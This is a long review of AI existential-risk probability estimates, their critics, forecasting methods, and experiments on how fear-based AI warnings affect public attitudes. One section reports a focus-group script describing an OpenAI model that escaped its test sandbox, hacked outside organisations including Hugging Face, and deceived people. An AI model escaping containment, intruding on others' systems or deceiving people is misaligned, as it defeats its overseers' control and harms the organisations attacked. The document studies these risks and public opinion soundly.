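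Induction, or reasoning from past cases, needs a reference class, which is a set of similar events to count. Car insurers, for example, use the accidents of similar drivers. Choosing a class always involves some judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts of fairly unusual events, such as a country leaving the eurozone, can be useful. But they think extinction by AI is much less like any past event. People have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes, but none of these shows whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or keep control of it. Counting the deaths AI has caused so far would not help either. titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, expects this to give a very low probability that applies to present technology and not to the systems people fear.

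Deduction can work without a close precedent if the theory is good enough. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and know how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises, so they can estimate how often one large enough to cause a global catastrophe should happen. Narayanan and Kapoor know of no comparable theory of technological progress or of how governments will respond to it. Carlsmith validly multiplies the probabilities of six premises, but he guesses those probabilities, including the 40% for premise 3, instead of deriving them from a theory. Splitting one large guess into six smaller ones makes his estimate easier to inspect but does not make it deductive.

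That leaves subjective probability, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They point to a 2022 tournament in which forecasters debated for months and their estimates still differed by a factor of at least 100. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' reasons and found the kind of speculation that anyone might offer about superintelligence.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record, which is often why people trust her judgement, is weak evidence of how well she predicts rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a probability below 1%. It would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% confident that the better forecaster would have the better Brier score. They conclude that nobody could detect a habit of exaggerating small risks.

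That conclusion is too strong. The figure of a trillion assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions, covering events of every probability, so luck hides the tiny difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, all about events with a true chance below 1%, about 800 questions are enough. Around four of those events would happen, while the exaggerator's forecasts would imply eight. So researchers could detect the habit with a few hundred questions about rare events. They still couldn't be sure that someone who is good at forecasting bank failures and power cuts is also good at forecasting the end of the world, which is the reference class problem again.

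Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, took a similar view in September 2026. He told AFP that percentages like Hubinger's are "absolutely unscientific", Prothom Alo reported. He is right if he means that no tested method produced them. But he also said the situation "is still controllable", which is a judgement about the same uncertain future, and he gave no tested method for that either.

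### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree that people can give probabilities to unique events, but they argue that estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe vary too widely and have too little support for a government to act on. The podcast Doom Debates, in *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), misses most of this argument when it accuses them of misunderstanding Bayesian epistemology, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief.

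Hickman gave a better reply, pointing out that Narayanan and Kapoor have their own implicit model of the future, because they claim that restricting AI development would probably make existential risk worse. "By how much?" she asked. Aryeh Englander raised the same problem in a comment on their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil. He wrote that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions would increase it. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute also doesn't try to quantify probabilities, yet it calls their picture of AI's future the "median outcome", which is a claim about probabilities.

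Narayanan and Kapoor republished the essay in 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. In a new preface they wrote that current estimates are "no more rigorous" than those of 2024, but that they don't think forecasters intend to mislead anyone. They said they wanted the people who hear these numbers, especially policymakers, to know that no validated method was used to produce them, and that they were not trying to make safety advocates give up probabilities. Their objection is limited to AI existential risk. Narayanan advises a panel that makes other forecasts about AI, and in *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* he and Kapoor accept calculations of expected harm for pandemics but reject them for AI existential risk.

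### Forecasts that no survivor can score

Philip Tetlock, who has studied forecasters for decades, holds them to account by tying each forecast to a measurable outcome, setting a deadline and waiting to see whether it was right. Harford (2026) remarks in *The problem with P(doom)* that waiting is "not wholly satisfactory" when the forecast is that everyone will die.

Forecasts of human extinction can be scored only if extinction does not happen. A forecaster who said 0% will then get a perfect Brier score of 0, and one who said 10% will get 0.01, however great the danger was. Rewarding forecasters for these scores would therefore always favor the lowest probability.

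Some parts of a forecast can still meet Tetlock's test. People could check Carlsmith's first premise and whether AI systems seeking power had caused a trillion dollars of damage. They could also check his fifth premise if disempowerment left people alive. A forecaster who breaks a claim into steps can therefore be corrected on more points than one who gives only an overall probability.

Tetlock is also part of the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of AI-caused losses of many sizes, from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. Harford thinks people might learn something about the larger losses from the smaller ones, which they will be able to observe. Physics connects small asteroid impacts to large ones, but the connection between small and large AI disasters is less clear. A run of moderate disasters might show that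 people can't control these systems, or it might lead to recalls, laws and bans that prevent something worse, which Carlsmith thinks is quite possible. People could therefore reasonably disagree about whether the same accidents should raise or lower their estimates of the chance of extinction.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

A calculated probability can be wrong because the calculation is. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what follows from this for very small risks. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument behind the estimate is sound. A safety report gives only P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe if its argument is sound. What people need is

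P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, so we give it only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, we still give the catastrophe only a one in a thousand chance. The case where the argument is sound adds just under one in a billion to the total risk. The case where it is flawed adds a thousandth of a thousandth, or one in a million. The total is therefore about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

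Most arguments have more than a one in a thousand chance of containing a flaw. Ord and colleagues examined an analysis of whether an American particle collider could destroy the Earth by creating "strange matter". The analysis, which had about 30 steps, put the risk below two in a billion per year. If each step had even a one in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being wrong. Experts make such errors even when the stakes are high. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of four to eight megatons and got 15, because they had left out the reactions of one form of lithium.

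They then applied the formula to the Large Hadron Collider. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running it, with 6.5 billion people at risk, then the chance that the safety argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is, has to be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be under 0.15%. They saw no good reason to be so confident about what would happen if the physicists had misunderstood the physics.

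In the AI debate, the formula most affects the estimates of people who claim to be nearly certain. In *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, Shapira interviewed Prakash Narayanan, a commentator on AI (not Kapoor's co-author), who put the probability at "literally zero". He argues that competition will keep any one AI system from taking over. If a listener is 90% sure that this argument is sound, and would put the risk at 5% if it isn't, her overall estimate is 0.5%. The formula also lowers very high estimates. If she thinks Yudkowsky's argument has a 20% chance of being flawed, and would put the risk at 10% if it is and at his 98% if it isn't, her overall estimate is about 80%.

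For estimates in between, the formula gives no general reason to raise or lower them. Ord and colleagues say the correction hardly matters near 10%, where it might add a thousandth of a percentage point. That is true when a flaw is very unlikely, but few people would be that confident in an argument about AI in 2070. Suppose Carlsmith's argument has a 30% chance of being badly flawed. His 5.1% then becomes about 9.6% if the risk in the flawed case is 20%, or about 4.2% if it is 2%.

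Someone still has to supply the 30%, 20% and 2% figures. Narayanan and Kapoor raise this objection to forecasters because no model can calculate the probability that it is itself wrong, so every careful estimate of AI risk ultimately relies on a guess. This also applies to careful estimates that the risk is negligible.

### Inaccurate, worse than words, or unfit for policy

Critics of p(doom) often conflate three claims: that the numbers are inaccurate, that they are worse than words, and that policy should not rest on them. Someone can accept any one of these without the others.

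There is good evidence that the numbers are unreliable. Carlsmith's estimate moved tenfold with his mood, and the philosopher Carissa Véliz, quoted in The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), thinks predictions vary so widely "because we are clueless". Talking Points Memo said that most insiders who fear extinction know very little about the fields in which they expect the disaster to begin. That lack of knowledge matters most for steps such as Carlsmith's fifth, which depends on weapons, infrastructure and governments as well as on AI. But the spread of estimates doesn't show whether they are too high or too low. If forecasts range from 0.1% to 50%, most of them must be inaccurate, but the risk could still be high.

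Words aren't necessarily better than numbers, because a researcher who writes "serious risk" instead of "10%" is reporting the same shaky judgement with less detail. Gold makes the stronger objection that listeners mistake a guess for expertise. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, likewise wrote that Hubinger's 10% sounds scientific. Experiments would be needed to show whether readers take it that way. If they do, Hubinger could reduce the problem by adding a range and saying that the figure is a personal judgement.

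Estimates also lose their original timeframes as people repeat them. Like the Los Angeles Times, Shendruk and The Irish Times shortened Hubinger's ten years; they gave the date as 2030. People may also interpret an accurately repeated figure differently. When she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, Lina Khan called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that description only for a figure about a thousand times lower.

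Words are better than numbers at describing what might happen. Harford tells of a computer manufacturer that carefully forecast how much computing power the world would want in the 1980s and 1990s. Even an exactly correct forecast could have been useless to its planners, because they did not seriously consider whether people would get that power from the mainframes the company sold or from laptops and game consoles. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* likewise argues for examining the routes to catastrophe and the assumptions behind the mathematics. Despite the article's title, Carlsmith's table helps people do this, while a bare "10%" or "serious risk" does not.

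The claim about policy rests partly on legitimacy. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a democratic state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that banned companies from releasing their models openly would owe those companies an explanation, and an expert's guess that the risk is 10% would be a weak one. They prefer policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible. Englander agreed, but asked why governments shouldn't also make sure their policies would help if the risk were high.

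Others think strong policies can be justified without a precise number. An article in Lawfare noted that governments often regulate before anyone has fully quantified a risk, and that when a technology carries a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, many scholars of regulation would let them choose the policy whose worst possible outcome is least bad. This rule still requires a rough probability, because if the risk didn't have to be nontrivial, the rule would apply to any imaginable disaster. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, modelled a planner who decides for all humanity, and found that she would pay a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction even if it were low. The exact level of the risk then matters less, but a government still has to estimate how much any particular programme would reduce it.

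A single p(doom) can't supply that estimate. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay explained why using the example of an asteroid. If astronomers found a large one heading for Earth, people would probably try to deflect it and might well succeed, so the overall chance of extinction could be low. It would be absurd to cancel the mission for that reason. Likewise, a forecaster who gives AI a 2% chance of causing extinction may be assuming that governments will step in, and one who says 20% may be assuming they won't. To choose a policy, a legislator needs two probabilities from the same forecaster, one with the policy and one without it.

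## What experiments with AI warnings have found

The most direct test of tone comes from Johanna Roniger's master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. Roniger randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles about AI or, in a control group, none of them. All three articles explained that AI was advancing quickly and that future systems might cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by getting out of control. The frightening article covered only these risks, the hopeful one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

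Participants then rated the existential risk from AI on a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). The frightening article raised ratings most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. Of those who read the frightening article, 9% chose the highest rating, compared with 2% of the control group, and they were only a third as likely as the control group to choose the lowest. But readers found the frightening article less credible, and Roniger's analysis suggests that this partly offset the effect of the fear.

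The pattern was different for policy. She asked whether participants would support a federal agency that regulated AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles increased support, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. Readers of the hopeful article were the most supportive on average, partly because they were more likely to think regulation would work, a belief that researchers call efficacy. With about 300 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small difference.

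The frightening article raised support for a six-month pause on some AI development more than the other articles did. People were more likely to want the pause if they felt more fear, and less likely if they felt more hope. The frightening and hopeful articles also slightly increased the number of people who said they intended to read or talk about AI risk in the next six months. Stating an intention is easier than acting on it, and Roniger did not check whether they did either.

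Roniger used only one article for each emotion, and one reader of her results pointed out that some other property of the articles might explain the differences. The hopeful article, for example, described work to reduce the risk, which gave readers a reason to lower their estimate of the danger whether or not it made them feel hopeful. An experiment on tone alone would need several articles per emotion, all containing the same facts. Roniger assigned the articles at random, but she couldn't randomly assign how frightened readers felt, and people who already thought AI was dangerous may have been easier to frighten. She warned that she had tested too many things without firm hypotheses and asked readers to be cautious.

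Her articles were designed to arouse fear, while Clark and Coxon described their own fear or their colleagues'. None of her articles expressed grief.

Attitudes to AI seem to depend partly on how much people read about its risks. In one experiment on Americans, 55% of those who saw a sentence warning that AI "could spell the end of humanity" supported its further development, compared with 58% of those who saw no such message. In May 2024, other researchers gave 877 people a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's risks and gave 1,330 others only a definition of AI. On average, the article's readers supported developing AI 0.67 points less on a seven-point scale and rated federal regulation 0.21 points more important. However, the article was about harms such as job losses and surveillance, so the experiment doesn't show what a longer warning about extinction would do. The researchers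 also removed people who had spent less than 30 seconds on the article but couldn't apply that rule to the control group, which may therefore have included more careless readers.

### The distraction hypothesis

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people to test the worry of *Nature*'s editors, which they call the "distraction hypothesis". The first and third took place in the United States, and the second was split evenly between the United States and Britain. One group saw five headlines about AI's existential risks, each with a short opening text. Other groups saw headlines about present harms or about benefits, and a control group saw none. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*.

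Participants rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how big their impact would be. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if the headlines had no effect, 69 tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce three or four apparent effects, so they also calculated p-values adjusted for the number of tests. The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines in points on each scale, with the adjusted p-value in brackets.

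| Rating | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000 people) | Study 3 (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 (below 0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI can cause existential harm (1–10) | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI can cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| AI can cause present harms (1–10) | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
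| Impact of present harms (1–10) | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing an existential catastrophe. If they had also distracted people from present harms, scores for those harms should have fallen. The only drop was 0.42 points in Study 2, which just missed the 5% significance threshold after adjustment. Study 3 had more participants and did not reproduce it. Its result is consistent with anything from a drop of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a small distraction remains possible, but a large one looks unlikely.

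In Study 1, the extinction headlines even made people think AI was more capable of causing present harms. This fits a suggestion in *Attention on existential risk from AI* that one AI risk need not take attention from another, even if people's attention is limited. Worry about extinction might instead take attention from subjects unrelated to AI, or make people notice AI's other harms. But in Study 3 the effect was smaller and no longer significant after adjustment.

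Gilardi said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that people are "much more worried" about present risks than about future catastrophes. Participants rated present harms as more likely but gave present and existential harms about the same score for impact. That is odd if they took human extinction literally. A scale that stops at 10 also leaves little room to rate extinction as far worse than mass unemployment.

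The main weakness of these ratings as a test of distraction is that participants can give both kinds of harm a 9, whereas a legislature has to set priorities. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* makes the charge of distraction about politicians. It notes that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning in September 2023, praised the voluntary rules of American companies moments later, and within months pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. This sequence does not prove that the warning influenced her, and experiments on the public can't show whether it did.

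### Extinction compared with jobs and children

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) made people choose between messages in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. In October 2025, they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each question showed four of the messages at random, and the participant picked the most and the least compelling. Everyone answered 15 questions, so each message appeared about 3,500 times. A message picked as best as often as it was picked as worst would score zero.

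Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Each theme's score is based on only three messages, a small sample of what could be said about it. One message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, pulled down the average for mental health, which was about zero without it. Better or worse wording might also have changed the score for existential risk.

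The test also only ranks the messages against each other, so it does not show which of the 18, if any, made people keener to act. Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which messages would lead people to sign a petition or contact a representative, but they asked participants to compare messages rather than counting signatures. Their focus groups give a reason to doubt that the winning theme would lead people to act. People cared a lot about jobs but rarely saw a threat to their own job as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

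The paper also gives reasons to expect warnings of extinction to fail. It draws on the psychological theory of terror management, which holds that reminders of death make people anxious and lead them to defend their self-esteem and their existing view of the world. The paper argues that people do this partly by avoiding or rejecting the message that reminded them. A title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* might therefore catch their attention and then provoke them to dismiss it. The paper adds that people underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives.

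The ranking doesn't show which of these explanations is right, and mortality avoidance fits some of the paper's other evidence badly. Weapons of mass destruction also kill people on a huge scale, but messages about them did better than messages about existential risk. Focus group participants repeatedly brought up Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer, two young people whose deaths Trippenbach and colleagues cite as examples of what AI can do to children. If reminders of death made people turn away, these stories should have put them off as well. The researchers say such stories hold people's attention because parents can easily imagine losing a child. That is plausible, but it explains the reactions by how easily people can imagine a death, so mortality avoidance isn't needed.

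The paper's discussion of *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, has the same problem. According to the paper, the film influenced public opinion and policy because many viewers had lived through the Second World War and everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima, so the explanation again relies on familiarity. The theory itself is also in some doubt, because more than a dozen laboratories in the Many Labs 4 project tried and failed to reproduce one of its classic results.

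A simpler explanation is that people find extinction by AI unlikely, as both experts and the public say in surveys the paper cites. People don't need a psychological defence against a danger they don't believe in. An experimenter could distinguish between the two explanations by comparing messages about two AI disasters, one deadly and one not, that readers find equally unfamiliar and unlikely.

The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and an agency called Blue State, and write that "we need to mobilize" parts of the public to demand policies against AI risk. They regard extinction as a real possibility, so they had no obvious motive to find that warnings about it fail. But the finding supports the campaign strategy they propose, and they chose the messages.

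That strategy could make AI an important political issue but also leave voters with a less accurate idea of how often its present harms occur. The paper notes that a memorable story can lead people to think an outcome is more common than it is, and recommends vivid stories of present harm "regardless of how common they may be". Soares's objection to SB 1047 also applies to campaigners who mainly fear extinction but talk only about jobs, because the reasons they give may not match the measures they ask for.

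### Executives' warnings and the Hugging Face break-in

In the summer of 2026, the consultancy Engagious compared a warning that relied on authority with one that relied on an event. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show their reactions as they listen. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as a reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

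For the August groups, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of an OpenAI model that escaped its sandbox (a closed environment for testing software), hacked outside organisations including Hugging Face, and deceived people. The consultancy reports a "sizable persuasive effect" on both sides. Most participants hadn't heard of the break-in, and many were horrified.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the break-in, because the consultancy changed other parts of the script at the same time. It dropped a claim that AI makes people dumber, and added a claim that AI is dehumanising and an admission that the risks sound like science fiction. It published no sample sizes or dial scores. To measure the effect of the break-in alone, it would have needed to assign people at random to scripts that differed only in that passage.

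Still, the break-in could reasonably persuade people whom the executives had not, because those people didn't have to trust the executives' motives. The incident is good evidence that a company can lose control of a model during a test, but much weaker evidence that such a loss of control could kill everyone. That depends on later steps, like the fifth premise in Carlsmith's estimate, so the break-in alone doesn't justify expecting extinction.

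The July groups also supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. These included federal testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and an emergency "kill switch". People can want all of these policies because of present harms, so support for them after a frightening warning doesn't show that people share the speaker's fear.

### Before and after a talk

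On March 11, 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, followed by 13 minutes of audience questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports survey responses from 89 people before and after the event. Participants picked one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, if companies carried on largely unimpeded.

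The average estimate, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 gave the same answer. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction by AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%.

People who knew less about the subject changed their estimates more. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, for an average rise of 12 percentage points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to follow up the counterarguments. Two people are too few to establish that, and the other experts may have kept their estimates because they had already heard the arguments. *Why do Experts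 Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) is consistent with this. In that survey, people with training or work experience in machine learning rated various statements about AI before and after a short reading, and none of the readings changed their ratings significantly.

Kestin and Soares had no control group. Some attendees may have felt they ought to give a higher number after an hour with the speaker, even though the survey was anonymous. About 180 people came, and 40 answered the first survey but not the second. If people who found the talk unconvincing were less likely to answer again, the average change would look too large. The audience was also unusual, because it started at around 50%, while AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. Soares, who gave the talk, also co-wrote the study.

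The change in people's confidence is better evidence of how well they reasoned than the change in their estimates. Before the event, 17% were very or completely confident in their estimates, and afterwards 28% were. Newcomers' confidence rose most, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. People who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident. This is consistent with belief updating, as Kestin and Soares say, but people often become more confident after a persuasive talk with bad arguments too. An hour's discussion can give a newcomer good reasons to change her mind about superintelligence, but it's less clear why it should make her much surer of a percentage on which researchers differ so widely.

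Other tests of warnings also lacked a control group. *Paper Summary* describes an earlier study of Americans and Dutch people in which everyone answered questions before and after seeing a media item about extinction by AI. In a pilot study by Noah C. Wilson, participants read a three-minute article explaining superintelligence. Afterwards, 52% were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56% were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. Without a control group, nobody can tell how much of the change came from the article and how much from taking part in a study that was plainly about AI risk.

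### Arguments, counterarguments and a stated 5%

In an informal poll, the research group AI Impacts gave some participants an argument with no relevant content, which can help show whether people respond to what an argument says. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports that about 570 Americans took part in four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. Participants gave their p(doom), read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was and gave their p(doom) again. One argument was presented, like the others, as showing that AI might threaten humanity, but its only point was that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

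This argument ranked third from the bottom at raising people's estimates but third from the top for being compelling. All eleven arguments had average ratings between 2 and 3 out of 5, and only about 45 people read each one, so chance could explain much of the exact order. Even so, the mismatch casts doubt on any study that asks people which warnings they find compelling, including the one by Trippenbach and colleagues. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero.

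In the main round of AI Impacts' poll, 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% left them unchanged. The average increase was about 1.3%, much smaller than at Harvard. In the first round, which included counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. A careful reader should lower an estimate after reading a good counterargument, though one commenter called it embarrassing that counterarguments could reverse the effect. AI Impacts didn't compare strong counterarguments with weak ones, so its poll can't show whether these readers were careful.

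The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates. Participants read that experts put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on human extinction, but they had started with a median p(doom) of 11% and an average of 24%, so the experts' figure was lower than most of their own. Two readers independently gave this as the explanation for the result. One of them, commenting on a copy of *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* on the forum LessWrong, suggested testing named experts with much higher or lower estimates. If the experts' 5% is about right, the argument made people better informed even though it didn't alarm them.

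This is the closest any of these studies came to testing the effect of a stated probability, but it isn't a close test, because AI Impacts didn't give other participants the same expert opinion without the 5%. A better experiment would randomly assign people to a fearful or a neutral warning, with or without a number. It would also show whether fear and a number together do more than either alone.

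### Attitudes and reasoning

The next table separates what each study learned about people's attitudes from what it learned about their reasoning.

| Study | Comparison | Outcomes on attitude | Outcomes that bear on reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roniger | Three articles and a control group | Perceived risk; support for an agency and for a pause; intention to read more | Whether support for regulation fits a belief that it would work |
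| Hoes and Gilardi | Three sets of headlines and a control group | Ratings of existential and present harms | Whether people can take one risk more seriously without dismissing another |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 18 messages against one another | Which messages people find most and least compelling | None |
| Engagious | Two scripts, a few weeks apart | Reactions to each script; support for six policies | Weak evidence on whether people respond to events more than to authority |
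| Kestin and Soares | The same people before and after | Estimated risk; whether it should be a global priority | Confidence, though without a test of whether the evidence justified it |
| AI Impacts | Ten arguments and an irrelevant one | Estimated risk; how compelling each argument seemed | Whether relevant arguments move people more than an irrelevant one |

Roniger's data would allow the best check on whether the policies people support fit their beliefs, because she asked the same people about the risk, whether they supported regulation and whether they thought it would work. People who were more afraid tended to support regulation more, as did people who thought it would be effective. That is roughly what we would expect on average if people were consistent, but she didn't report how many wanted regulation they thought useless, or opposed regulation they thought would prevent a likely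 disaster.

No study in the table tested people's knowledge with factual questions, so none shows whether a warning made their beliefs more accurate. AI Impacts let participants explain themselves in their own words, and a coder could have rated the reasons they gave, as researchers do with speeches in parliament. It mostly found the comments hard to reconcile with the numbers. The studies also took their final measurements within minutes or hours of the warning, so they would not have detected a reader who chose 7 out of 7 right after a frightening article but went back to 4 by the following week.

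## How fear and grief affect reasoning

Psychologists have studied fear in experiments since the 1950s, and they know much more about fear in general than anyone knows about fear of AI. Most of their experiments study emotions that readers or viewers feel, whereas Clark showed his own emotion in his speech, which may affect people differently. For example, a calm description of a flood can terrify people who live by the river, but a speaker in tears may only embarrass them.

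### Threat and remedy

The best-known account of fear appeals is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed in 1992. In this model, people who hear about a threat first judge how bad it would be and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or remote, they ignore it. If it frightens them, they ask whether the recommended response would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy). Those who answer yes to both try to control the danger, and the rest try to control their fear. According to *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions*, people controlling the danger might look for information or plan to get vaccinated, while people controlling their fear might avoid the message, reject it or play down the threat.

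Howard Leventhal and two colleagues showed in 1965 that practical help can make people much more likely to act on a warning. They gave Yale students leaflets about tetanus, some much more frightening than others. The more frightening leaflets gave students a better opinion of vaccination but hardly changed how many got the free injection. About 3% of students who received only a leaflet got the injection, compared with 28% of those who also received a campus map and help planning when to go.

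In his post, Hubinger told readers about an enormous threat and then said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for dealing with it. Under Witte's model, many frightened readers would be expected to look away or decide that he was exaggerating.

Reviews of the experiments only partly support that prediction. Witte and Allen (2000), in *A meta-analysis of fear appeals*, found that strong fear appeals persuaded people more than weak ones, but that strong fear combined with low efficacy (little sense that one can act to avert the threat) produced the most defensive reactions. Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, combined 248 samples with 27,372 participants. On average, frightening messages moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour 0.29 standard deviations in the direction the message recommended. At that effect size, a random person from the frightened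 group would be closer to the recommendation than a random person from the comparison group about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The average effect was 0.43 standard deviations for messages that included a statement about efficacy and 0.21 for those that didn't. Fear appeals without such a statement were therefore weaker on average, but they didn't backfire.

These findings are compatible, because a message can make some readers defensive and still persuade more people than it repels. Effects also vary widely around the average from study to study. In one bulimia experiment that Tannenbaum and colleagues included, the frightening message moved people 0.60 standard deviations the wrong way when efficacy was low and 1.40 the right way when it was high. Each comparison had only 22 people, so the exact figures mean little, but a writer can't assume that any particular message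 will have the average effect.

In a stricter test, researchers vary threat and efficacy separately and then measure what people do. Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, found only six studies that met this standard. In those studies, a greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high, and then by 0.31 standard deviations. *Sixty years of fear appeal research*, a review of six meta-analyses, likewise concluded that information about how to cope matters more than the threat. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* quotes two psychologists who pointed out that fear alone doesn't predict "whether people will sell their stocks, listen to the weather report, or start running".

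Making an already frightening message more frightening seems to add little to its effect. Tannenbaum and colleagues compared high with moderate levels of fear in 21 samples and found a difference close to zero, though the data were compatible with a modest effect in either direction. They also tested predictions from terror management theory about messages that mention death, and the data supported none of them. This is another reason to doubt that mortality avoidance explains why messages about extinction did badly in Trippenbach and colleagues' ranking.

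### Why health campaigns are an imperfect guide

Of the 248 samples, 202 concerned health. The topic may not matter much, since the average effect was 0.28 for health messages and 0.31 for the others. The remedies differ more. A student can get a tetanus injection in an afternoon, and doctors know that it works. A voter who fears superintelligence can write to a legislator, but one letter rarely changes a law, and experts disagree about whether a pause or a new agency would reduce the risk. If she rates efficacy low in both senses, she may be judging the situation correctly.

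This also limits what we can conclude about hopelessness from the meta-analysis. Tannenbaum and colleagues recorded whether each message contained a statement about efficacy, not whether readers believed there was a remedy. Most smokers already know that they could avoid harm by stopping. Few people who read that AI might kill everyone could think of a remedy themselves, so a warning without one might do worse than the 0.21 average suggests.

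Roniger's hopeful article increased support for regulation partly through readers' belief in it, so campaigners could make a warning more persuasive by promising that their policy will work. But if the evidence for the policy is weak, a confident promise will leave readers with less accurate beliefs. To be honest about what a policy can achieve, campaigners might propose a smaller step with a clear purpose, such as requiring companies to report incidents, and say which part of the problem it would leave unsolved.

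In these experiments, a fear appeal succeeds if people move toward its recommendation. That is a reasonable measure for messages against smoking, which we know is dangerous, but frightening messages can work just as well when there is nothing to fear. In Smart and Fejer's 1974 experiment, which is also in the meta-analysis, frightening messages about marijuana had almost no effect on non-users' intentions and slightly increased users' willingness to take it. A frightening message about a drug the researchers had invented moved intentions by 1.66 standard deviations in the recommended direction.

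Participants had little to weigh against the warning because nobody had met anyone who had taken the imaginary drug. People have no experience with superintelligence either. Those who know little about a threat may be easy to frighten whether or not it's real, so we can't judge the size of the risk from how strongly they react.

AI warnings also tend to come from people whose motives are disputed. Fukada's 1975 experiment varied both efficacy and the credibility of the source in messages to Japanese women about syphilis testing. The table gives the effect of the frightening message in standard deviations, as Tannenbaum and colleagues calculated it. Each figure comes from 76 women.

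| | Less credible source | More credible source |
|---|---|---|
| **Low efficacy** | −0.19 | 0.58 |
| **High efficacy** | 0.31 | 0.89 |

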